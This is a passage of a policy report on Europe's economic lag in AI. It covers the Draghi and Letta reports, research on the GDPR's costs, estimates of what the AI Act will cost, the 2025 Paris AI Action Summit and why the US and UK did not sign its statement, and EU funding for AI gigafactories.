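Enrico Letta, also a former Italian prime minister, had delivered a report on the EU's single market, *Much more than a market*, to national leaders in April 2024. Letta argued that finance, energy and telecommunications still operated largely as national markets, which kept European companies small. He also proposed a "fifth freedom", for research and innovation, alongside the free movement of goods, services, people and capital. Draghi relied on this analysis and gave the single market no chapter of its own. Both men argued that companies suffered from too many different rules, and Letta's remedy was often a single European rule in place of 27 national ones.

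EU leaders responded on 8 November 2024 with the European Council's *Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal*. It called for a "simplification revolution" that would give businesses a clear and simple framework and drastically cut administrative, regulatory and reporting burdens, above all for small and medium-sized companies. The declaration was not binding, but the Commission has proposed ten packages of legal amendments since February 2025. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, describes these packages as a response to the calls by EU leaders.

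AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, pointed out that leaders praised both reports but took up only some of their ambitious ideas. Simplification was probably the easiest to accept because it costs national budgets little. Joint borrowing and a common financial markets regulator would require governments to share money or power.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

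Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes that strict digital regulation is what held Europe back. She accepts that American technology companies are ahead, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* notes. But her *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) attributes their success to more basic features of the American system that the EU has not managed to copy. She points to a large unified market, deep capital markets, bankruptcy law that lets founders fail and try again, and an ability to attract talent from abroad.

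Draghi's own figures give her a good deal of support:

| Measure | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Share of venture capital funds raised worldwide | 5% | 52% |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion |
| Pension assets as a share of output, 2022 | 32% | 142% |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths graduates per million people, per year | 845 | 1,106 |
| Computing and communications graduates per million people | 203 | 335 |

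EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion for American households. But much of Europe's business finance comes from banks, which struggle to judge a start-up whose main assets are software and ideas. American pension funds are much larger and give innovative companies a source of long-term capital that most EU countries lack.

Draghi suggests that investors put less money into European start-ups partly because the start-ups have less room to grow, so a lack of money may not be the root of the problem either. A company that expands from Lisbon to Warsaw faces new tax, labour and company laws, while one that expands from California to Texas stays largely within one market. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the US.

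Bradford argues that insolvency law discourages risky ventures because it has harsh consequences for founders whose companies fail. Draghi stresses that each country ranks creditors differently, so an investor in another country cannot easily tell how much they would recover if a company failed.

Energy prices are a weaker explanation for why Europe fell behind in technology. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and about 60% of them call energy prices a major obstacle to investment. But much of that gap opened with the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, long after Europe had fallen behind. High prices are more of a problem for the future, since data centres use so much electricity.

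The productivity gap began to widen in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years before the GDPR applied, which also counts against digital regulation as the main cause. In addition, EU digital laws generally cover American companies when they serve European customers, so American and European companies face the same rules inside the EU. Regulation could still hurt European companies more, because American ones can grow first in a less regulated home market and spread the cost of compliance over larger revenues.

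Bradford's comparison shows that most of the lag can be explained without regulation, but it cannot rule out that regulation did harm. Her explanation also overlaps with Draghi's, because a fragmented market is largely one with 27 sets of rules. The AI Act was partly an attempt to prevent such fragmentation, and removing EU rules could worsen it if national governments then wrote their own.

### What the GDPR did to companies

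The GDPR is the best available test of whether EU digital rules slow companies down, because it has applied long enough for its effects to be measured. Draghi relies on *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), which uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare its EU customers with similar US customers before and after the law took effect. Relative to the US firms, EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15%. The economists estimate that firms behaved as if data had become about 20% more expensive. Draghi cites increases in the cost of data of 24% in software and 18% in manufacturing and services.

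According to Euronews (2025), Draghi used the 20% figure a year later to argue for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. The study's design is strong, but the figure is easy to misread because it refers to the cost of data, not the total cost of running a business. For most manufacturers, data is a small expense. The GDPR also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, so some of the fall in storage is an intended effect of the law. The study does not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained.

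Two other studies come closer to measuring innovation. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU with those in the US and elsewhere. After May 2018, young EU technology companies closed fewer financing rounds than their foreign counterparts and raised less money in each. The study covers only the early period, when some investors may have waited to see how authorities would apply the law.

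*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This is the most dramatic of the three results and perhaps the least secure, because the Play Store is a worldwide market and there was no comparable store that the law left untouched. Other changes in the same months could account for part of the drop. Many of the lost apps had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know in advance which would have succeeded.

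All three studies find a cost, so it is hard to argue that the GDPR was harmless to business. The estimates of what companies spent on compliance are much less reliable. Draghi gives costs of up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized companies and up to €10 million for large organisations. The second figure appears to come from a survey in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. He also cites another estimate, an average of about €1.3 million for large companies plus €1.1 million a year for maintenance.

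### Estimates of what the AI Act will cost

Nobody has measured the cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The main estimates date from 2021 and concern the Commission's first draft. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that an average high-risk system would cost €170,000 and expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, about 4% of that cost. Checking that the system complied could add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission thought only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

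The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, gave a far higher estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. A small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

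Both sides drew on the same study, which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels had led for the Commission. Three of its researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank behind the €31 billion figure had misused their work. Their own estimate of up to 17% in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already. A careful developer tests its software and documents its data anyway, so the law adds less to its costs. The €31 billion is therefore not a credible estimate of the Act's added cost.

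The Commission's figure of 4% probably understates the burden on small companies because it leaves out the quality management system that every high-risk provider needs. The CEPS study put the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The initial cost alone is 4% to 7% of a year's revenue for a start-up with €5 million in turnover, but negligible for a company with €10 billion. The final Act lets the smallest companies use a simplified version, but many start-ups are too large to qualify.

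These calculations also predate the rules for general-purpose models and leave out what companies may spend on lawyers while the technical standards are unfinished.

### How much of Draghi's case the evidence supports

There is good evidence for the productivity gap and technology's part in it, and for the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), found that each of the main digital laws is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gives the example of a company that falls under the GDPR, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (a law on the security of digital products), each with its own deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities. Removing such duplication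 would save money without lowering protection, and is the part of the simplification agenda with the fewest drawbacks.

The evidence that the EU regulates far more than the US in general is less convincing. Draghi contrasts about 13,000 EU acts between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 pieces of federal legislation and 2,000 resolutions in the US. He admits that differences between the legal systems obscure the comparison. The US count covers what Congress passed, so it omits state laws and the many rules that federal agencies issue, while the EU count includes detailed implementing measures that resemble agency rules.

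In business surveys, more than 60% of EU companies call regulation an obstacle to investment. About the same share cite each of two other obstacles, energy prices and a lack of skilled workers. "Regulation" in these surveys can also mean tax or labour law, which the AI Act does not cover.

The claim that the AI Act held Europe back has the least support. Draghi's figures on AI funding and models run to 2023 or early 2024, but the Act's first duties, the bans and staff training, did not apply until February 2025. Investors could have reacted in advance, since the Commission had published its draft in April 2021 and the dispute over foundation models was public. But no good study has isolated such an effect, and Europe already had far less venture capital before the draft appeared. The GDPR's costs are a reasonable warning of what the AI Act might do to smaller companies, but they do not suggest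 that delaying or trimming the Act would close much of the gap in AI investment, which was $8 billion against $68 billion.

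## The Paris summit of February 2025

The wish to catch up with American investment also shaped the third summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France named it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of private investment. China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to. Many people who had wanted a successor to Bletchley thought governments had given up their one regular meeting on the dangers of the most advanced models, while the organisers thought they had opened the meeting to subjects and countries that Bletchley had left out.

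### How France redesigned the meeting

France volunteered to host a summit after Bletchley and chose the name "AI Action Summit" early. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, was already using it in a 2024 podcast on Audioboom. *From Safety to Action*, in Tech Policy Press, quotes her explaining that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks".

The meeting was also much larger. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries (*France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS). India co-chaired the summit. It sat on the steering committee, took part in all five working groups and jointly led the one on global governance (AI Action Summit, *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*). That group met for seven months and included 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations,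 according to its chairs (Singh and Verdier, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

The working groups had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the subject of the whole Bletchley meeting, was now part of the trust theme, together with cybersecurity and disinformation. The agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. Bouverot said beforehand that there was no evidence of that risk.

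Companies and investors had a more prominent place than at earlier summits. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a week of events, with a scientific conference, a cultural weekend, a forum on 10 February and the leaders' meeting on 11 February. Companies, banks and investors met that same day for a "Business Day" at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. The heads of OpenAI, Google and the bank JPMorgan attended the summit, according to USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).

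### What the statement contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is about two pages long and, like the earlier declarations, not legally binding. Its signatories want to widen access to AI and to make it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy. They also want innovation without market concentration, positive effects on jobs, less environmental harm and more international cooperation.

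The statement contains few practical steps. Nine countries launched a platform to support public interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed a commitment made at the United Nations to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

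One short paragraph deals with safety. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there. The only specific risks the signatories promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", meaning disinformation and similar problems. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, risk thresholds, model testing or the International AI Safety Report, which came out less than two weeks before the summit.

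| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments behind the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries and the EU |
| Severe risks from advanced models | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 27 nations agree to develop shared thresholds | Not mentioned |
| Companies | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | 16 promise safety frameworks | Statement notes the earlier promises |
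| New work | Safety report | Network of safety institutes | Public interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs |

Some of this change had begun in Seoul, where leaders named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. But they added those goals to detailed work on severe risks, most of which they left out in Paris.

### How many governments signed

Published counts of the declaration's signatories range from 57 to 61, mainly because some include regional bodies and others only countries. The version that Macron's press office issued on 11 February numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Including those two bodies gives the "60 countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign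 international AI declaration*. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs".

Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave a total of 61 signatory countries, excluding the EU and the African Union. That total could include late signatures, since BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* had reported that more countries might join. The best-supported figure for the summit itself is 58 countries, because the Canadian copy names them all.

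### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice president, addressed the leaders on 11 February, in his first speech abroad since taking office. In his *Remarks* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", stay free of ideological bias and create jobs for American workers. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

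Vance criticised two European laws by name, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the GDPR. He accused the Digital Services Act of making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He argued that the GDPR burdened small firms with endless legal costs and that some had blocked European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His speech turned a debate about how Europe should regulate itself into a dispute between governments, at a time when President Trump was also imposing tariffs on European steel and aluminium.

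Research on the GDPR supports Vance's claim that the law was costly for business. He was less convincing when he attributed American investment in AI to an "open regulatory environment", because he left out America's larger pool of venture capital and more unified market. He also argued that dominant companies often ask for safety rules to keep rivals out. That concern is reasonable, but in Paris the large companies used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products, according to CSIS.

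Vance also warned against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian governments, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He cited CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, both major Chinese exports, but did not name China. DW reported that he left after his speech and missed Macron's closing address.

### Why the US and UK refused, and China signed

The US government gave no official reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report published in *The Times* during the summit that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.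 If that report is accurate, the US got only the first of these demands, as the final text mentioned both the environmental impact and the United Nations. US pressure may not explain the omission of existential risk, since France had already kept loss of control off the agenda.

The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated both objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. She added that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

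Britain's explanation fits the text, which doesn't mention national security and, according to a footnote, covers only civil uses of AI. The text's vagueness seems a weaker reason for refusing it, since the Bletchley Declaration also had little practical detail. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. That is a plausible benefit for Britain, but no direct evidence shows it was the motive. The government had time to decide, because the Council of the European Union (2025) was already circulating the statement to EU governments on 7 February.

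China had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so its signature in Paris continued an existing policy. The refusal of Britain and the United States to sign was a larger change, because Britain had started the summits and most of the leading developers were based in those two countries. The Paris text was not meant to influence how companies build or test the most advanced models, and it could have done little to influence them without the support of both governments.

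### Investment, red tape and the public interest

Macron first announced the €109 billion on television on 9 February, the evening before the summit. According to Piquard, in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, he called it the French equivalent of Stargate, an American data centre project, allowing for the difference in size between the two economies. In his speech the next day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He told investors that France had 35 sites ready for data centres, produced more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power, and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before.

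The €109 billion was private money, and much of it was conditional. Reuters reported that it included €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield and financing from the United Arab Emirates that could reach €50 billion in the years ahead. Together these could make up nearly two thirds of the total. The pledges listed by Reuters also include more than €1.2 billion that Amazon had already promised in May 2024. There is little evidence of what investors have since spent. In its review of a 2026 French investment summit, the news site ActuIA still lists Brookfield's €20 billion as "announced".

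Macron told the investors that Europe was "most of the time too slow" and had to simplify its rules. He promised to speed up permits for data centres the way France had sped up the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral. But he also defended regulation, and the BBC quoted him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a similar position in her summit speech (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones and added, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She rejected the idea that Europe had already lost to the US and China, and wanted it to concentrate on using AI in industry. She also launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion. The same week, the Commission announced it would withdraw its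 proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

Bortoletto (2025) wrote in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence* that Brussels appeared to be moving closer to Washington. That is fair on tone and investment, but the two still differed widely on the law, since von der Leyen promised to make the AI Act easier to follow and Vance wanted other countries to copy America's lighter approach.

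The main public-interest project was Current AI, a foundation that Macron launched with an endowment of $400 million. The statement lists Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia as founding members of the platform behind it. The foundation supports resources that anyone can use, such as open-source tools and data sets in languages that commercial developers neglect. Before the summit, Bouverot planned for governments to provide half of its money, and industry and philanthropists a quarter each. The endowment was large for a new foundation, but less than half a percent of the investment Macron announced for France.

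### Whether Paris abandoned safety

In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the series begun at Bletchley was the only forum dedicated to extreme risks from the most advanced models, while the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already discussing AI's wider effects on society. It was meant to build scientific agreement about those risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and begin cooperation between rival countries. In Paris, by his account, participants held hastily arranged talks on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, also complains that the organisers left the report to a side event.

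Both writers wanted a summit about safety, so their disappointment is not surprising, but CSIS describes the programme in much the same way. Its conclusion that safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents slightly exaggerates, since the statement has a short paragraph on it. The organisers' own plans are better evidence. In their press kit, they had promised to "take stock" of companies' voluntary safety commitments. The commitments made in Seoul were due at this summit, and several companies had just published their frameworks, but CSIS found that none presented one there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the statement.

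The organisers argued first that many countries had been left out. According to the AI Action Summit press kit, only seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. For most of those 119, access to computing power and skills is a more immediate concern than how companies in California test their new models. The UN Secretary-General told the summit that the world must avoid a division into AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also spoke about not leaving the global South behind, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports. The summit's new subjects mattered in rich countries too. One was energy, which no earlier summit had discussed. The press kit cites a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

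Some outside observers agreed that the change was overdue. An article on eTrade for all called the summit a success that moved the debate from safety to innovation and the public good. Three Oxford researchers welcomed the move away from "AI safety" but thought the summit had missed a chance to improve global governance (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*). Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argues that the word "safety" made people associate the government institutes with fears of human extinction, when the institutes were working on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. This is a good argument for a different name but a weaker defence of the Paris statement, which covers only disinformation.

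Attendance and the working groups show that France brought in more countries, but the list of signatories changed less. Of the 58 countries that signed the statement, 27 were EU members. Seven African governments signed, up from three at Bletchley, as did the African Union Commission. CSIS found few concrete actions in the statement and no substantial commitments on the environment. The new subjects were added to the agenda, but mostly without the money or deadlines that would have made the broader summit more useful to poorer countries.

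France could have added jobs, energy and access while keeping the safety report and the company frameworks in the main programme, so the need for a wider agenda does not explain why the report and frameworks were sidelined. Practical safety work, such as the report and the institutes' tests of models, continued elsewhere, but the summit no longer gave heads of government an occasion to discuss the results with each other and with the companies.

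Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to bring safety back to the next summit, arguing that a meeting that covered everything would produce weak results on each subject. He preferred a smaller, separate process on security risks, which he thought the Trump administration might accept more easily because it would not require broad regulation. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. France nevertheless announced that India would host the next one, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*.

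## EU spending plans for AI, from InvestAI to the next long-term budget

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI in Paris with a target of €200 billion for AI in Europe. Its largest project is a set of AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training advanced models. Private companies would build them with EU support. Almost two years later, the EU has set aside €1 billion for the gigafactories. It has not yet chosen a site, and it will pay nothing until the first centre opens, probably in 2028.

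### How the EU pays for AI

The EU budget follows a seven-year plan, the multiannual financial framework, and the current one runs from 2021 to 2027. National governments have to agree on each framework unanimously, with Parliament's consent. The framework sets the size of programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which pays for computing power, digital skills and the use of new technology. A Commission president who announced an AI initiative in 2025 could therefore do little more than move money between existing programmes. Large new sums have to come from the framework that starts in 2028.

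National governments also contribute money. They help fund the biggest computers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the EU and participating countries. It has deployed 12 supercomputers so far, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

The European Investment Bank (EIB), which the member countries own, lends money that it raises on financial markets. A loan can make a project possible, but €1 billion in loans is worth much less to a company than €1 billion in grants because the company has to repay it. In December 2025 the bank and the Commission agreed to work together on gigafactories. DevelopmentAid's *EIB and European Commission team up to finance AI gigafactories* reports that the bank will explore loans to supplement the public grants.

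Private investors are supposed to supply most of the money, through pledges that nobody can enforce, like those France announced at the Paris summit.

### From InvestAI to the Competitiveness Fund

InvestAI is a target with no budget of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that, the day before the launch, a group of more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI, said international investors had "earmarked" €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years. Von der Leyen then announced that the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion. The main item was a new €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The first EU money was to come from existing programmes.

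The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 turned the target into a work programme. It covered computing, data, skills, companies' use of AI and simpler rules, and aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It relied partly on AI factories, public supercomputing centres whose staff help start-ups and researchers use the machines. There are now 19 at various stages, plus 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. The AI factories have advanced further than any other part of the EU's plans. JUPITER, the German supercomputer behind one of them, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

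The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 sought to increase the use of AI by European companies, few of which use it. It directed about €1 billion from existing programmes to sectors such as health care, manufacturing and energy, and encouraged companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. Because the money is spread over so many sectors, it can pay for pilot projects and advice but not much equipment.

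The Commission planned the Cloud and AI Development Act to support the data centre goal through faster permits and easier access to energy. The Act is part of a "tech sovereignty package" that also came with a further €100 billion investment target, as Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* notes. Parliament and the Council must approve the Act, as they did the AI Act. Faster permits cost the EU budget almost nothing, and an investor who already has the money may gain more from connecting to the grid a year sooner than from a subsidy.

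Most of the new public money would come from the EU's next seven-year budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund of €409 billion for 2028 to 2034, including the Horizon research programme. About €51.5 billion of it would go to digital technology, where AI would share the money with chips, networks and quantum computing. Because the fund is still a proposal, all EU amounts after 2027 in the gigafactory tender, published in July 2026, are indicative.

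### How a gigafactory would be financed

The EuroHPC JU opened the tender on 30 July 2026. It plans up to seven gigafactories, four medium-sized and three large, on terms set out in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026):

| Per site | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
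| EU money for the first phase (firm) | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion (depends on the next budget) | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The chip numbers are given in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, so a site with newer chips needs fewer. JUPITER, Europe's best existing machine, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. A medium-sized gigafactory can therefore open at roughly JUPITER's size and triple its capacity later.

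A consortium of companies, investors and public bodies bids to build and run a site. If it wins, it signs a contract for up to six and a half years and has 18 months to open the site. It pays for the building, the equipment and the running costs. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the participating governments buy a guaranteed share of its computing time, paying in instalments over five years. The governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The public side acts as an "anchor customer", whose long-term order should make it easier for the consortium to borrow.

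The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. A medium-sized site needs at least €588 million of equipment to receive the full €100 million for its first phase. A large site would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion over both phases, which is more than the EuroHPC JU's indicative minimum cost of €4 to €5 billion for an entire gigafactory. The EU may therefore spend less than the maximum, even if the next budget provides all the money.

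This arrangement protects taxpayers well. If a consortium runs out of money before its facility opens, the EU loses nothing because it has not bought anything yet. But the consortium also gets no cash from the EU during construction, when it needs cash most. Companies that can already borrow billions will handle that more easily than a group of smaller European firms.

### Why the EU has not chosen any sites

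Interest in the gigafactories was high at first. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen welcomes “massive interest” in setting up artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later put the proposed investment at more than €230 billion over three to five years.

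In December 2025 Virkkunen expected the formal call in January or February 2026, Agence Europe reported. The EU first had to change the regulation governing the EuroHPC JU, which it did in January. The call came out at the end of July. By then the number of planned sites had risen from five to seven. Eighteen countries had signed up to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

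In October the EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of offers three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for projects of this size usually submit at the last moment. The official reason for the next delay is more informative. On 5 November the EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures and commit their share (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The deadline for the large sites stayed at 3 December.

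Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for the first phase of their bid, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). That is exactly the national share for one large site. Spain has secured another €50 million for the expansion, but the full national share could reach €800 million. In mid-November the Catalan government was still approving the sale of 132,000 square metres of land for the site, at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

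The EuroHPC JU plans to select the winners in early 2027. The Commission wants the centres to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That target now looks optimistic for the medium-sized sites, because a consortium that bids in February, signs in the spring and uses its full 18 months would open its site in the autumn of 2028.

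### What has become of the €200 billion

Three quarters of InvestAI's total, €150 billion, consists of private pledges. The other €50 billion is the EU's top-up, and from the beginning it was hard to tell how much of that was new. Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel questioned the level of public investment in the gigafactories, Dataconomy reported. The tender now gives a clearer answer for the gigafactories, though not for the rest of the top-up:

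| Source of money | InvestAI target, February 2025 | Gigafactories, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors | €150 billion | More than €20 billion expected |
| EU, redirected within the 2021–2027 budget | Part of the €50 billion | €1 billion, firm |
| EU, new money from 2028 | Part of the €50 billion | Up to €4 billion, undecided |
| National governments | No separate figure | €1 billion to match the firm EU money; up to €4 billion later |
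| Public money paid to gigafactories | – | None |

Firm public money comes to €2 billion if national governments provide their full share. That is 4% of the €50 billion top-up and 1% of the €200 billion. If the next budget provides the full amount in the tender, the public total rises to €10 billion, half of it from national governments. In February 2025 the Commission spoke of a €20 billion fund, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because that fund was also meant to attract other investors.

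The table leaves out research grants, the Apply AI money and about €10 billion of EU and national support for AI factories. Counting them would raise the public total considerably, but the EU had already planned to spend nearly all of this money or had moved it from elsewhere. The table also leaves out private data centres with no link to the gigafactories. Some of the €150 billion has probably gone into these, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. In EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), Open Future describes a "significant transparency gap" between the announcements and the actual flow of money.

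The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in May 2024 that the Commission did not systematically monitor how its AI investments performed. Its special report, published before InvestAI existed, also cited estimates that the gap between EU and US AI investment had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The Commission could have answered the criticism of its monitoring by publishing regular updates on InvestAI that listed redirected money and private pledges separately.

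If investors and governments delivered the full €200 billion over five years, InvestAI would bring in €40 billion a year. The €2 billion of firm public money, also payable over five years, comes to €400 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $91.4 billion for 2025, about €81 billion at that year's average exchange rate. That is about twice the full annual InvestAI amount and about 200 times the firm public money per year. Alphabet forecast roughly twice as much capital spending for 2026.

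Some of Alphabet's spending is unrelated to AI, and some of it pays for data centres in Europe. The EU's contribution is also meant to attract private money. But even the whole €30 billion gigafactory programme, spread over the six and a half years of the contracts, would amount to less than €5 billion a year.

Estimates of China's AI investment vary with what they include. Private investors put $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States, according to Stanford figures cited by Communications of the ACM. Those figures omit state funds and the data centres that large companies pay for themselves. Bank of America included both when it estimated China's AI capital spending for 2025 at $84 to $98 billion, more than half of it from the government. By that estimate, China spent about as much as Alphabet and about twice InvestAI's yearly target.

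### Who would use the computers

The Commission's main argument for gigafactories is that limited access to computing power has held back Europe's AI researchers. Virkkunen says that Europe has 30% more of them per person than the United States. The Commission also wants start-ups and public bodies to have access to computing power located in Europe and subject to European rules.

Those 76 proposals came from organisations that want to build or run a centre, so they are little evidence of how many customers would rent capacity in one. The public order will fill only a small part of each site. If the EU and a national government together spend €200 million at a medium-sized site over five years, and an hour on one H100-equivalent chip costs €2.50, they could rent about 1,800 chips around the clock, or 7% of the 25,000 at opening. At half that price, they could rent less than 15%. The consortium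 has to find commercial customers for the rest, and few European companies train very large models.

The tender lets a site open with a few big customers, including American cloud companies, provided it has a plan to widen its customer base later. This makes the site more likely to survive, but for the first few years much of a "European" gigafactory could serve the companies that already dominate the market.

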